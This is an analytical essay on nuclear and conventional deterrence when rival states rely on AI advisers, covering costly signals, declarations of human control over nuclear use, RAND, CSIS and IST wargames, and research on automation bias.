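# Deterrence when both sides rely on AI advisers

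## Deterrence, signals and what an AI adviser does

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making it expect more harm than gain from acting. Whether it works depends on what the adversary's leaders believe. Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, estimate what other states intend and draft options for leaders, all of which shape those beliefs. Some analysts conclude that a state making a threat must now consider how both the other side's leaders and its software will interpret it. Evaluating that conclusion requires some vocabulary, most of it from the Cold War, and a fairly exact understanding of which jobs the AI does.

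### A guardian, an ally and a rival

Suppose a guardian state has promised to defend an ally, and a rival wants an island that belongs to the ally. If the guardian threatens war to keep the rival from landing troops there, it is using deterrence. If the troops have already landed and the guardian threatens war unless they leave, it is using compellence, which means using threats to make an adversary do something, or stop something it has begun. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the economist Thomas Schelling in distinguishing the two by their relation to the status quo, which deterrence upholds and compellence tries to change. In that tradition, deterrence has failed once force is used, whereas compellence can include a limited amount of force. By contrast, Lonergan cites work by Dima Adamsky on Russia, where strategists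 see deterrence as more of a continuum that continues into the conflict itself.

According to Lonergan, Schelling thought a deterrent threat works only if the rival understands what the guardian forbids and what will follow if it disobeys. The punishment must harm something the rival values, so the guardian needs to know what that is. The rival must also believe that the guardian will carry out the threat and that it will leave the rival alone if the rival complies, since otherwise the rival gains nothing by holding back. All these conditions concern the rival's perception, which the guardian can influence but not control.

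Most of the theory deals with credibility, the degree to which the target believes that a state will carry out its threat or promise. Credibility depends partly on capability, which a rival can judge by, for example, counting the guardian's ships. It also depends on resolve, which is how willing a state is to accept the losses of fighting over the matter in dispute. Nobody outside the guardian's government can observe its resolve directly.

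### Why words persuade little, and what persuades more

A guardian loses almost nothing by announcing that it will fight for the island. One that would secretly rather give up the island than fight has good reason to make the same announcement, so the rival learns little from it. Trager (2024) writes in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* that threats that bring no direct loss to the side making them sometimes cannot change perceptions between bitter adversaries, and amount to "cheap talk".

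Nuclear weapons make the difficulty worse. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration threatened to answer even minor aggression against American allies with general nuclear war. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) describes how Schelling and others objected that if an ally were attacked, Washington would have to choose between suicide and surrendering the ally's territory, and that an enemy who expected it to surrender the territory would not believe the threat.

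A state can convey its resolve with a costly signal, an act that works because an unresolved state would lose too much by copying it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal.

The guardian can signal its resolve by sinking costs, which means spending money up front on something like mobilising troops. Suppose keeping the island out of the rival's hands is worth 100 to a resolved guardian and 20 to an unresolved one, and sending a fleet costs 30. The unresolved guardian would lose by sending the fleet even if the fleet were certain to scare the rival off. A rival that sees the ships and knows roughly what they cost can therefore infer that the guardian is resolved.

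Or the guardian can tie its hands by having its president pledge on television to defend the island. The pledge does the leader no immediate harm, but it creates an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers for making a public threat and then backing down. An unresolved leader who expects to back down will hesitate to make such a pledge. If the audience cost is high enough, a leader who would otherwise have let the island go may fight when the rival calls the threat, because retreat has become the worse outcome. Such a pledge is a commitment, a step that binds a state's later choices or penalizes departing from them.

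In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation combines the two, because the state pays for it whatever happens and it also raises the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive later. In a model with both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. A rival that sees warships approaching therefore has good evidence of resolve, but it still has to judge whether the deployment is a bluff.

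Scholars also dispute how often states tie their hands. Schelling's tools included alliance treaties and "tripwire" forces, such as the small American garrison in West Berlin, whose soldiers' deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of a war. Reiter argues that this picture of the Cold War is wrong. He thinks governments keep their commitments flexible because they fear that a binding promise will drag them into the wrong war. If he is right, many signals that look binding leave the government a way out, and whoever reads them has to look for it.

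### One deployment, five tasks

Now the guardian sends a carrier group towards the island. Inside the rival's government, an AI could have a part in five tasks.

1. Detecting the signal. Satellite images, radio traffic and port records show ships leaving, and a system flags the departure as unusual.
2. Estimating the intent behind it. The ships may be on a scheduled exercise, or bluffing, or preparing to fight.
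3. Listing responses: ignore the ships, protest, put the rival's own fleet to sea, land on the island before the carriers arrive.
4. Recommending one of them.
5. Executing one, for instance by firing coastal missiles when the ships cross a certain line.

An AI adviser is a system that helps a human decide by detecting, estimating, listing options or recommending one. If a system carries out a response without a fresh human decision, it is an automated system. The most famous example is the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for nuclear retaliation.

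Military writing makes a similar distinction in different terms. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, uses a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot engage a target until an operator selects it and authorises the attack. A human "on the loop" can stop the system, but the system can choose and attack targets without the human's input. By the terms used here, a system with a human on the loop counts as automated, because it will act if its supervisor does nothing.

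Advice can still greatly affect the outcome. If the system that watches the ports misses the carriers, the guardian has paid for a signal that the other side never received. If the estimate of intent is "routine exercise", a landing seems to carry little risk. And a leader who is given three possible responses will probably not think of a fourth.

### What militaries have disclosed

The American record is the fullest, and it consists mostly of announcements. *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, a January 2026 press release from the Department of War (until recently the Department of Defense), lists seven projects, two of which bear on the five tasks. "Agent Network" is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target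 to striking it, so the project runs from advice up to the edge of automation. The release does not specify where along the way a human decides. "Project Grant" is about deterrence itself and is supposed to replace "static postures and speculation" with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", but the release does not include details of how.

The same strategy gives military personnel access to commercial models, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, through a platform called GenAI.mil. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that the platform has nearly two million users. The article mainly covers a speech about what Admiral Richard Correll, whose command is responsible for the American nuclear arsenal, wants from AI. Correll said AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them, and can supply decision-support tools and wargames that model missions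 quickly. Those uses correspond to detecting signals and working out responses. He added that AI will not replace humans for key decisions.

Estimating intent is harder to find in the announcements. The nearest example is a diagram in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University. It shows machines already handling the front end of the decision cycle, where an organisation observes its surroundings and orients itself, and working again at the back end. A second panel shows a proposal to move the human out of the cycle to a supervisory position above it, known as "on the loop".

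Actual use is even harder to establish. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the US Army has experimented with generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years, but they consider its real effect on human thinking and decisions unexplored. There has also been some wartime use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 *Washington Post* report that called Anthropic's model Claude central to the American campaign in Iran. AI use in nuclear operations seems to lag behind. Analysts interviewed by War on the Rocks in 2026 judged that it was "clearly taking a back seat" to AI use in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

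For China the evidence is thinner and less official. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* cites Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as saying that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. This is an outside analyst's description of an aim and does not establish which tasks Chinese systems perform today. Britain's defence AI strategy of 2022 promised human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which allows for such use without confirming any.

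None of this would let an outsider know which model a particular general staff uses to estimate intent, or how much weight the staff gives the estimate. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on President Biden's National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the way each country is building AI into its military is "obviously a well-kept secret".

### The declarations of human control

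Governments have said more about the last step, the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having declared that people will keep control over nuclear use. The wording of these declarations varies a good deal, as the Arms Control Association's collection shows.

| State | Where it said so | What humans are to control |
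|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022; report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy and joint paper with the US and France, 2022 | Political control of the weapons; all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on use |
| France | The same joint paper, cited again in 2026 | As in the joint paper |
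| China | Biden–Xi statement, 2024; arms control white paper, 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; "ultimate responsibility" and all relevant weapons systems |
| Russia | Report to the treaty conference, 2026 | Human judgement is to play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| India | Statement in Geneva, 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on use |

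The Biden–Xi statement is the only one that two rivals made together. When the two presidents met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) noted that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Vaddi, whose side had worked for the statement for a couple of years, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, but he was pleased to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting.

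The statement with China is narrower than the American Posture Review because it mentions only the decision. The Review required a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as executing it, so it at least touches on advice. Even the Review's wording lets AI help inform the decision, provided a human takes part. Chris McGuire, who suggested a pledge of this kind when he worked at the White House in 2021, thinks the idea was garbled into "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications, the network that carries warnings up to leaders and orders down to the forces). He expects AI to be hugely useful in early warning and wants the restriction to cover only the decision to launch.

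Leaders have since loosely extended the principle beyond nuclear weapons. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (quoted in Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

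When other countries tried to strengthen the principle, the nuclear-armed states did not support them. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI. It also raises the concern that AI could distort the setting in which leaders make decisions. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school, six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command systems.

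*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also found limited clarity about what states mean by "human control" or "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association knows of no agreed limits or guidelines on the use of AI tools in nuclear operations, and of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. Its separate article, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that the consensus about launch decisions overshadows the harder problem that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in the information they act on.

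Suppose the rival in the example has nuclear weapons and has made all of these declarations. Its AI adviser classes the guardian's carriers as a bluff and ranks a quick landing first among three options. The rival's leader reads the summary, agrees, and orders the landing. A human made the decision and nobody used a nuclear weapon, so the rival has kept to all of its declarations.

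## The argument that a rival's AI is now part of the audience

In the island example, the guardian paid for a carrier deployment, the rival's adviser classed it as a bluff, and the rival's leader ordered a landing. The guardian might conclude that it should have planned the deployment for the adviser as well as for the leader. That would mean treating the adviser as a machine reader, an AI adviser considered as the recipient and interpreter of the other side's signals. The case for doing so needs five premises:

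1. Leaders' beliefs about other states increasingly pass through AI advisers.
2. What the advisers produce changes what leaders believe or choose.
3. The advisers read signals differently from people.
4. An outsider can learn how a rival's advisers read.
5. The outsider can adjust its signals accordingly.

The first three premises, if true, establish that the rival's AI adviser matters, but the guardian can't work out from them what signal to send. Suppose the rival will land if it puts the chance that the guardian will fight below 40 per cent, and will attack the carriers first if it puts the chance above 80 per cent. Between those figures, it will do neither. Human analysts looking at the carriers would have said 60. The adviser's figure differs from theirs by 25 points, and the guardian doesn't know in which direction. If the figure is 35, the guardian should send more ships. If it is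 85, more ships would make an attack even more likely, and the guardian should pull some back. So the guardian knows that its signal may fail but doesn't know how to change it. The best it can do is hedge, perhaps by telephoning the rival's leader.

The guardian therefore has to know which way the adviser errs and be free to act on that knowledge. For example, the guardian might discover that the adviser gives great weight to tanker aircraft but be unable to move any, because it needs them elsewhere or its ally would panic if they left.

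### What already passes through an adviser

The ongoing 2026 war between the United States and Iran provides some of the clearest evidence of AI shaping military judgement. *Artificial Intelligence, Deterrence and the Psychology of War*, from the Pakistani research institute CISS, describes how American forces used Palantir's Maven system, with Claude built in, to analyse intelligence, rank targets and assess strikes. They hit around 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said AI had cut some processes from hours or even days to seconds.

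There is less evidence of AI being used to judge whether a rival intends to start a war than of it being used to rank targets. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) cites reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have tested systems that predict an adversary's attacks. Erskine and Miller think AI will inevitably contribute more directly to decisions about going to war, though they accept that this is still speculation. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites a December 2023 paper by Chinese military researchers that describes experiments in using commercial language models to outwit opposing forces. He also cites the researcher Hyuk Kim, who found signs that North Korea uses machine learning to wargame artillery fire and who infers that strategic planning will come next.

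Erskine and Miller suggest that AI output could change leaders' minds because of automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. They add that a foreign government may have more than one AI adviser to influence. The American intelligence community has 18 organisations, many of them jealous of one another, and each may build its own systems. A president could receive several machine assessments that disagree, or a single one that averages them. A foreign government that tailored its signal to one agency's system would then reach only part of its audience.

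### RAND's game of thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) was an early attempt to work out how machines affect deterrence. The report, by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, deals with conventional conflict and covers automated systems as well as advisers. It classifies each side by whether humans or machines mostly make the decisions, and by which of them are mostly present on the battlefield.

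| | Mostly people present | Mostly machines present |
|---|---|---|
| **People mostly decide** | Lower risk of escalation, higher cost of miscalculation | Lower risk of escalation, lower cost of miscalculation |
| **Machines mostly decide** | Higher risk of escalation, higher cost of miscalculation | Higher risk of escalation, lower cost of miscalculation |

The reasoning is that human decision-makers have time to look for a way out, and that losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. According to an article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, Japan and the United States mostly had people deciding and machines at the front in the game, while China mostly had the reverse.

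Mixing people and machines also adds to what each side has to understand. In traditional deterrence, two leaders try to understand each other, which makes two paths, one in each direction. With one leader and one machine on each side, there are four parties and twelve paths. Eight run between the two sides, and four run between a leader and that leader's own machine. RAND calls these additional pathways of understanding. A guardian that aims a signal at a rival's adviser depends on two of the paths, because the adviser has to interpret the guardian's leader and that leader must already understand the adviser.

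The wargame was set in a future in which China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the question was whether making decisions at machine speed could also make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article, China's first move was to announce that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI decision-support system, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China just watched. Next, China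 followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side was baffled and saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.

China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and the American and Japanese forces sank a crewed Chinese submarine. These were the first deaths, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". China launched a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets. The fleets withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

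RAND reports that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. Handing missile defence to a machine resembles tying one's hands, because the human commander gives up the chance to hold fire. But in the one instance the Japanese article describes, the signal had no visible effect on China. A satellite cannot photograph a change in a software setting, and Lonergan observes that secrecy and the opacity of AI make it especially hard to signal a capability by demonstrating it.

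RAND also found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but this finding applies mainly to automated systems. The destroyer example is more relevant to advisers because a machine proposed a move, a government carried it out, and the other side could not tell what the move meant.

RAND's 2020 report concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the human signalling involved in deterrence, especially de-escalation. The report lists this among the implications for deterrence, separately from the insights of the wargame, so it is better treated as an expert forecast than as an experimental result. RAND also made the forecast before governments had language models that could process a diplomatic note along with radar tracks.

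### Reasons to expect a different reading

Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* offers a reason for RAND's expectation. AI finds patterns in data that its designers have judged representative of the past, whereas a crisis depends on what particular people intend now. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy could establish that there were missiles on the island, but he needed to know how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, which he could not learn by counting them. The article cites the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's warning that simplified models draw attention to indicators that make sense within the dataset but may be misleading or irrelevant outside it.

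This argument is persuasive for a system that counts ships and flights. It is weaker for a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of writing about bluffs, face-saving and back channels, and can read the rival's speeches as well as its port records. People don't observe intent directly either, and Just Security concedes that they have never judged resolve reliably. An AI adviser's reading still depends on which data its operators connect to it and which past cases it treats as similar, so it can differ from a human analyst's, though not necessarily for the worse.

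Most direct comparisons of people and language models don't measure how each interprets an adversary's moves. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), for instance, gave the same fictional US–China crisis to 107 national security experts and to simulated players run by language models. It compared their behavior, which shows only indirectly how they interpreted the other side's moves.

A signal may also fail without the adviser misreading anything. Cronin argues that if planners in Beijing or Pyongyang believe AI lets them predict what the United States will do, they may discount American words and even actions meant as signals.

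Suppose, for example, that a resolved guardian is four times as likely as an unresolved one to send carriers. A rival leader who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the guardian was resolved should raise that estimate to 80 per cent on seeing the carriers. If an AI forecast had already persuaded the leader that the chance was 10 per cent, the same carriers should raise it only to about 31 per cent, and in the earlier example the rival would then land.

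To overcome such a forecast, the guardian would need to send a signal that involved much greater sacrifice or risk, or already have a record of behaviour that led to a different forecast, which it can't create during a crisis. AI forecasts can also help deterrence. Cronin allows that AI may make leaders more careful by giving them an accurate picture of the danger of war. A guardian that really would fight benefits when its rival can predict this, while one that is bluffing is worse off.

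### A mobilisation that stops halfway

A signal that depends on what a state does not do is a harder test of whether machines interpret signals differently than people do. Suppose the guardian calls up its combat units and sends half the fleet, but leaves the hospital ships in port and the ammunition in its depots. It wants the rival to understand that it is serious and that there is still time to talk.

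An adviser could read this as preparation for an attack. In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, James Johnson warns that a system designed to seek tactical advantage might mistake a bid to de-escalate for the prelude to an imminent attack. He adds that an algorithm built to pursue fixed goals might misinterpret an adversary that signals resolve while seeking to avoid a fight. The guardian is doing both here. Expert players in a crisis game run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies similarly worried that a rival's AI-assisted warning systems might not be able to distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation.

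The opposite error is possible too. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the report on that game, points out that wars are rare, so a system that has learned from past events would tend to treat a build-up as one of the many that did not lead to war. It would then report the build-up as routine, and the rival would miss both the threat and the offer.

A third reading, that the guardian is bluffing, may be sound. In the earlier example of a costly signal, a fleet cost 30 and the island was worth 20 to an unresolved guardian. Half a fleet costs 15, so an unresolved guardian that expected half a fleet to scare off the rival would come out 5 ahead and has a reason to send one. Stopping halfway removes some of the expense that made the guardian's mobilisation convincing. A careful human analyst would also notice this.

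Timing makes the signal harder for any reader to interpret. On the third day, a mobilisation that will stop halfway looks the same as a full one still under way. Faster warning only means that the rival faces this ambiguity sooner. A June RSIS commentary (2026) therefore suggests that before acting on an AI-enabled warning, governments should ask whether others would see the response, whether they could reverse it, and whether it would narrow their options before they were confident they had read the warning correctly. If the rival responds to the half-mobilisation by putting its own fleet to sea, the guardian's offer of talks may expire before anyone recognises it.

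So the case supports the third premise only in part. The ships are equally ambiguous to people and machines. People have an advantage if they know something the adviser doesn't, such as what the guardian's ambassador said over dinner, but that advantage shrinks if someone gives the adviser a note of the conversation. The experts disagree about whether a machine would overstate or understate the danger, so the guardian doesn't know which way to correct its advice.

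### Learning how the adviser reads

Some military planners already assume that they can find out how an opponent's algorithms work. Defense One (2025) describes commentary by analysts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that urges planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions and then manoeuvre in unexpected ways to confuse them. The commentary is mostly about drone swarms and target-identification systems. An opponent can provoke a drone swarm and watch what it does, but an AI adviser that estimates intent gives its answer privately to a few officials. Outsiders see only what the government does afterwards, which may have had other causes.

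Governments also have good reason to hide the details. Anthony Finkelstein, then Britain's chief scientific adviser for national security, told Lawfare that a state wants others to know it has such systems but not how they work. Such secrecy may suit a state that wants its AI to deter rivals, but it keeps those rivals from learning how to communicate with the AI. Even full access might not be enough for them to learn this. League and Dawson (2026) used their own AI players in a wargame between two nuclear-armed states, and still wrote in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that they did not know where the escalation came from.

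A government may not understand its own AI adviser much better than a rival does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Space*, Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020) consider a satellite that trails another country's national security satellite without doing anything hostile. They argue that decision-makers need to know why a system has classed such behaviour as a threat, so that they can judge the advice and explain their response to others. They expect more signals to be misread if that explanation is missing. A rival also loses one more source of information, because officials can't reveal or leak a reason they don't know.

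Even a guardian that knew how the rival's AI adviser interprets signals would have to find one that suited its other audiences, because the rival's leader, the guardian's ally and the guardian's own voters would all see it too. If the guardian sent hospital ships to sea because the adviser gives them great weight, the rival's admirals might conclude that war was coming.

### Are the leaders still the real audience?

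The most serious objection to this argument is that strategy remains a contest between human leaders. On this view, AI is just another office tool, and a guardian that worries about a rival's AI will neglect the leader who makes the decisions. The players in the CSIS game generally saw their crisis this way, and they wanted diplomats to carry clear messages to the other side's leaders.

The reply is that leaders never see the raw signal. Someone detects the ships, someone else decides what they probably mean, and the leader gets a page or two. This was true long before AI, so the reply is less dramatic than it first sounds. States have always depended on the other side's intelligence analysts to interpret their signals. AI changes the problem only to the extent that its interpretations differ from those of the analysts it assists or replaces, or that leaders trust it more than they trusted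 those analysts.

Direct contact gets around some of this, but a leader can make the same claim whether or not it is true. The guardian's leader can telephone to explain that half the fleet stayed home to leave room for talks. The rival's leader will then ask the staff whether the fleet's movements fit that explanation, and the staff will look at the AI adviser's analysis of them.

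## How people treat machine advice, their own and the rival's

If the rival's AI adviser classifies the guardian's half-mobilisation as a bluff, the rival's leader can still overrule it. The guardian can plan its signal with the adviser in mind or ignore the adviser. Researchers have studied both choices with human participants, but they have studied the guardian's much less, and most studies of the leader's choice use tasks far simpler than judging what another state intends.

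### Signalling to a rival whose AI is known or unknown

The crisis games CSIS ran in early 2023 came closest to testing the guardian's choice. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, a nuclear power whose treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. CSIS invented the countries so that players would be less influenced by their views of real ones. Purple's moves followed a script that the players didn't know about, and it escalated in every round whatever Green did.

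CSIS assigned the players at random to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups had the same briefing on the crisis, the military balance and Green's aims, and only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its national security system, and that the two sides were evenly matched. The other knew that Purple had such AI but not how Purple used it.

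In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic responses, graded from 1 (mildest) to 6. In the second round, Purple hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange with cruise missiles, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Green directly, including its early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In both the second and third rounds, players chose a military response, named the part of Purple's military network it should affect, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

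| What CSIS compared | AI known | AI unknown | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: kinds of response | Mixed several kinds | Mixed several kinds | No |
| Round 1: average level of escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
| Rounds 2 and 3: part of the network to hit | Leaned towards data processing and decision-making | Leaned towards weapons | No |
| Round 2: risk of nuclear escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
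| Round 3: risk of nuclear escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
| Round 3: force of the military response | Limited strikes | Harder strikes, still non-nuclear | Yes |

The average signal level in round one was similar for both groups, but players who knew about Purple's AI chose ten signals at the lowest level, against four in the other group. Level 3 signals made up 36 per cent of the first group's choices and 60 per cent of the second's. CSIS explains that the first group expected Purple's AI-enabled network to detect faint signals, so these players could send them while looking for a way out of the crisis. The second group used stronger moves to probe Purple's capabilities and resolve.

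By round three, players in the first group said they were signalling to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders, and were trying to leave both sides a way to stop. The second group argued for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning a heavier blow now to prevent worse later. CSIS thinks these players struck harder to compensate for how little they knew about Purple's AI.

### How much 29 players can establish

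With 14 or 15 people on each side, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, such as 25 per cent of one group doing something against 75 per cent of the other. So the five null results make it unlikely that knowledge of a rival's AI greatly changes how experienced people handle a crisis, but a smaller effect that would still matter to a real government could easily have gone undetected. CSIS goes too far when it treats the null results as evidence against the view that AI makes escalation more likely.

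The round-one pattern is suggestive at best. The percentages imply about 39 choices in each group, or 13 players making three choices each. Even if those choices were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one at level 3 four to seven times in a hundred, depending on the standard test used. But they weren't independent, because each player made three of them and players in the same room talked to each other, so one persuasive player could have shifted several people's answers.

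The significant result in round three deserves more weight, but CSIS made six comparisons. If the intelligence estimate had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. The players who knew about Purple's AI may also have held back for another reason. In discussion they expressed more concern about a limited nuclear strike, which is a good reason for restraint whether a person or an AI interprets the signal.

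The main limitation, which a larger sample would not fix, is that both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games can't show whether people signal differently to a rival that uses AI than to one that doesn't. CSIS wants future games to include a rival with no AI. One group also learned both what Purple had and that Green could match it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of parity. Players might have struck just as hard at a rival whose submarine fleet was unknown. And because Purple followed a script, the games recorded the signals players sent but could not test whether a person or machine would have understood them.

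The players' comments are still useful because they show that some experienced practitioners, once they had a description of the rival's AI, began to treat it as part of their audience. The idea of a machine reader is therefore not just academic, though these players had just read a briefing that drew their attention to the AI.

### Experts who discount machines

People may also judge a rival's machines more harshly than its people. *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with American national security experts. When a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, the experts thought retaliation more deserved if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved. This finding and a British survey on automated nuclear threats, described in War on the Rocks, both concern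 weapons, so they apply to advisers only by analogy. But the finding suggests that a government whose AI misread a signal would be unlikely to get much sympathy by blaming the software.

The same research found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. In the island example, this would reduce the adviser's influence whichever way it erred. A rival's leader would be slower to land if an AI, rather than a person, reported that the guardian was bluffing, and slower to attack the carriers if it reported that war was coming.

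Participants in a tabletop exercise run by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, also had more confidence in advice from humans than in advice from machines, though the exercise did not measure how much more. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, in which participants acted as national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. AI took on more of the work as the game went on, first fusing data, then supporting decisions, then helping to choose targets. The wider project drew on senior American officials and AI researchers.

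Some players said that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt a human intelligence report but not how much to doubt an algorithm's. Others replied that people probably overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. The policy specialists distrusted systems they found hard to understand, while the AI researchers asked whether such systems could exist. Players had little objection to a tool for reducing casualties but argued over "DialY", which analysed the risk of escalation and so came closest to a machine reader. Some would keep the AI running through the crisis to test it but were not comfortable using its output.

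They also worried that an adversary might rush an AI system into service without proper testing, or fail to correct its biases. Some proposed telling the adversary that their own systems were still experimental, but the adversary would have no easy way to check this.

The exercise was a structured discussion with no control group, and its report appeared only three months after the release of ChatGPT. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) provides more recent evidence, although its survey dates from October 2023. The respondents were officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw future generals and admirals. Each officer rated their trust in several imaginary AI technologies whose features varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 when humans and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. It was 0.70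 at the highest precision and 0.59 at the lowest. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, so the officers did not seem to trust AI more just because a rival was using it.

Lushenko presents these as attitudes to AI in strategic decisions, but the scenarios described the army using new technology in a large war, for jobs such as strikes, protection and intelligence collection. An officer might trust AI to find tanks but not to judge whether a foreign president is bluffing.

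### Whether people change their minds

The trust people report on a questionnaire is an imperfect guide to what they do when a machine's advice contradicts their own view. Automation bias may lead them to trust the machine too much. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject an algorithm in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is better.

Trusting machine advice too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air defence missiles killed three people, after the system's automated identification failed and its operators followed a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified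 the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which includes air defence among its case studies, warns that even knowledgeable users can make obvious errors when they rely on automation.

The largest experiment on the subject, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct and whether its source had finished testing and training.

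People switched 23 per cent of the time. They switched most often for a human when the source was well tested, but more often for an AI when it was still in testing. The predicted chance of switching on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent for those in the middle, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

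Switching to the AI's answer is not always a mistake, however. The curve combines people who replaced a wrong answer with a right one and people who were misled. Its high-knowledge end is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. If the curve is right, though, the sceptical officials in the IST exercise may come to rely on AI too much as they get used to it, before they learn when to doubt it. Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as knowledge and experience grow, which could be true in the long run even if the bias increases over the next few years.

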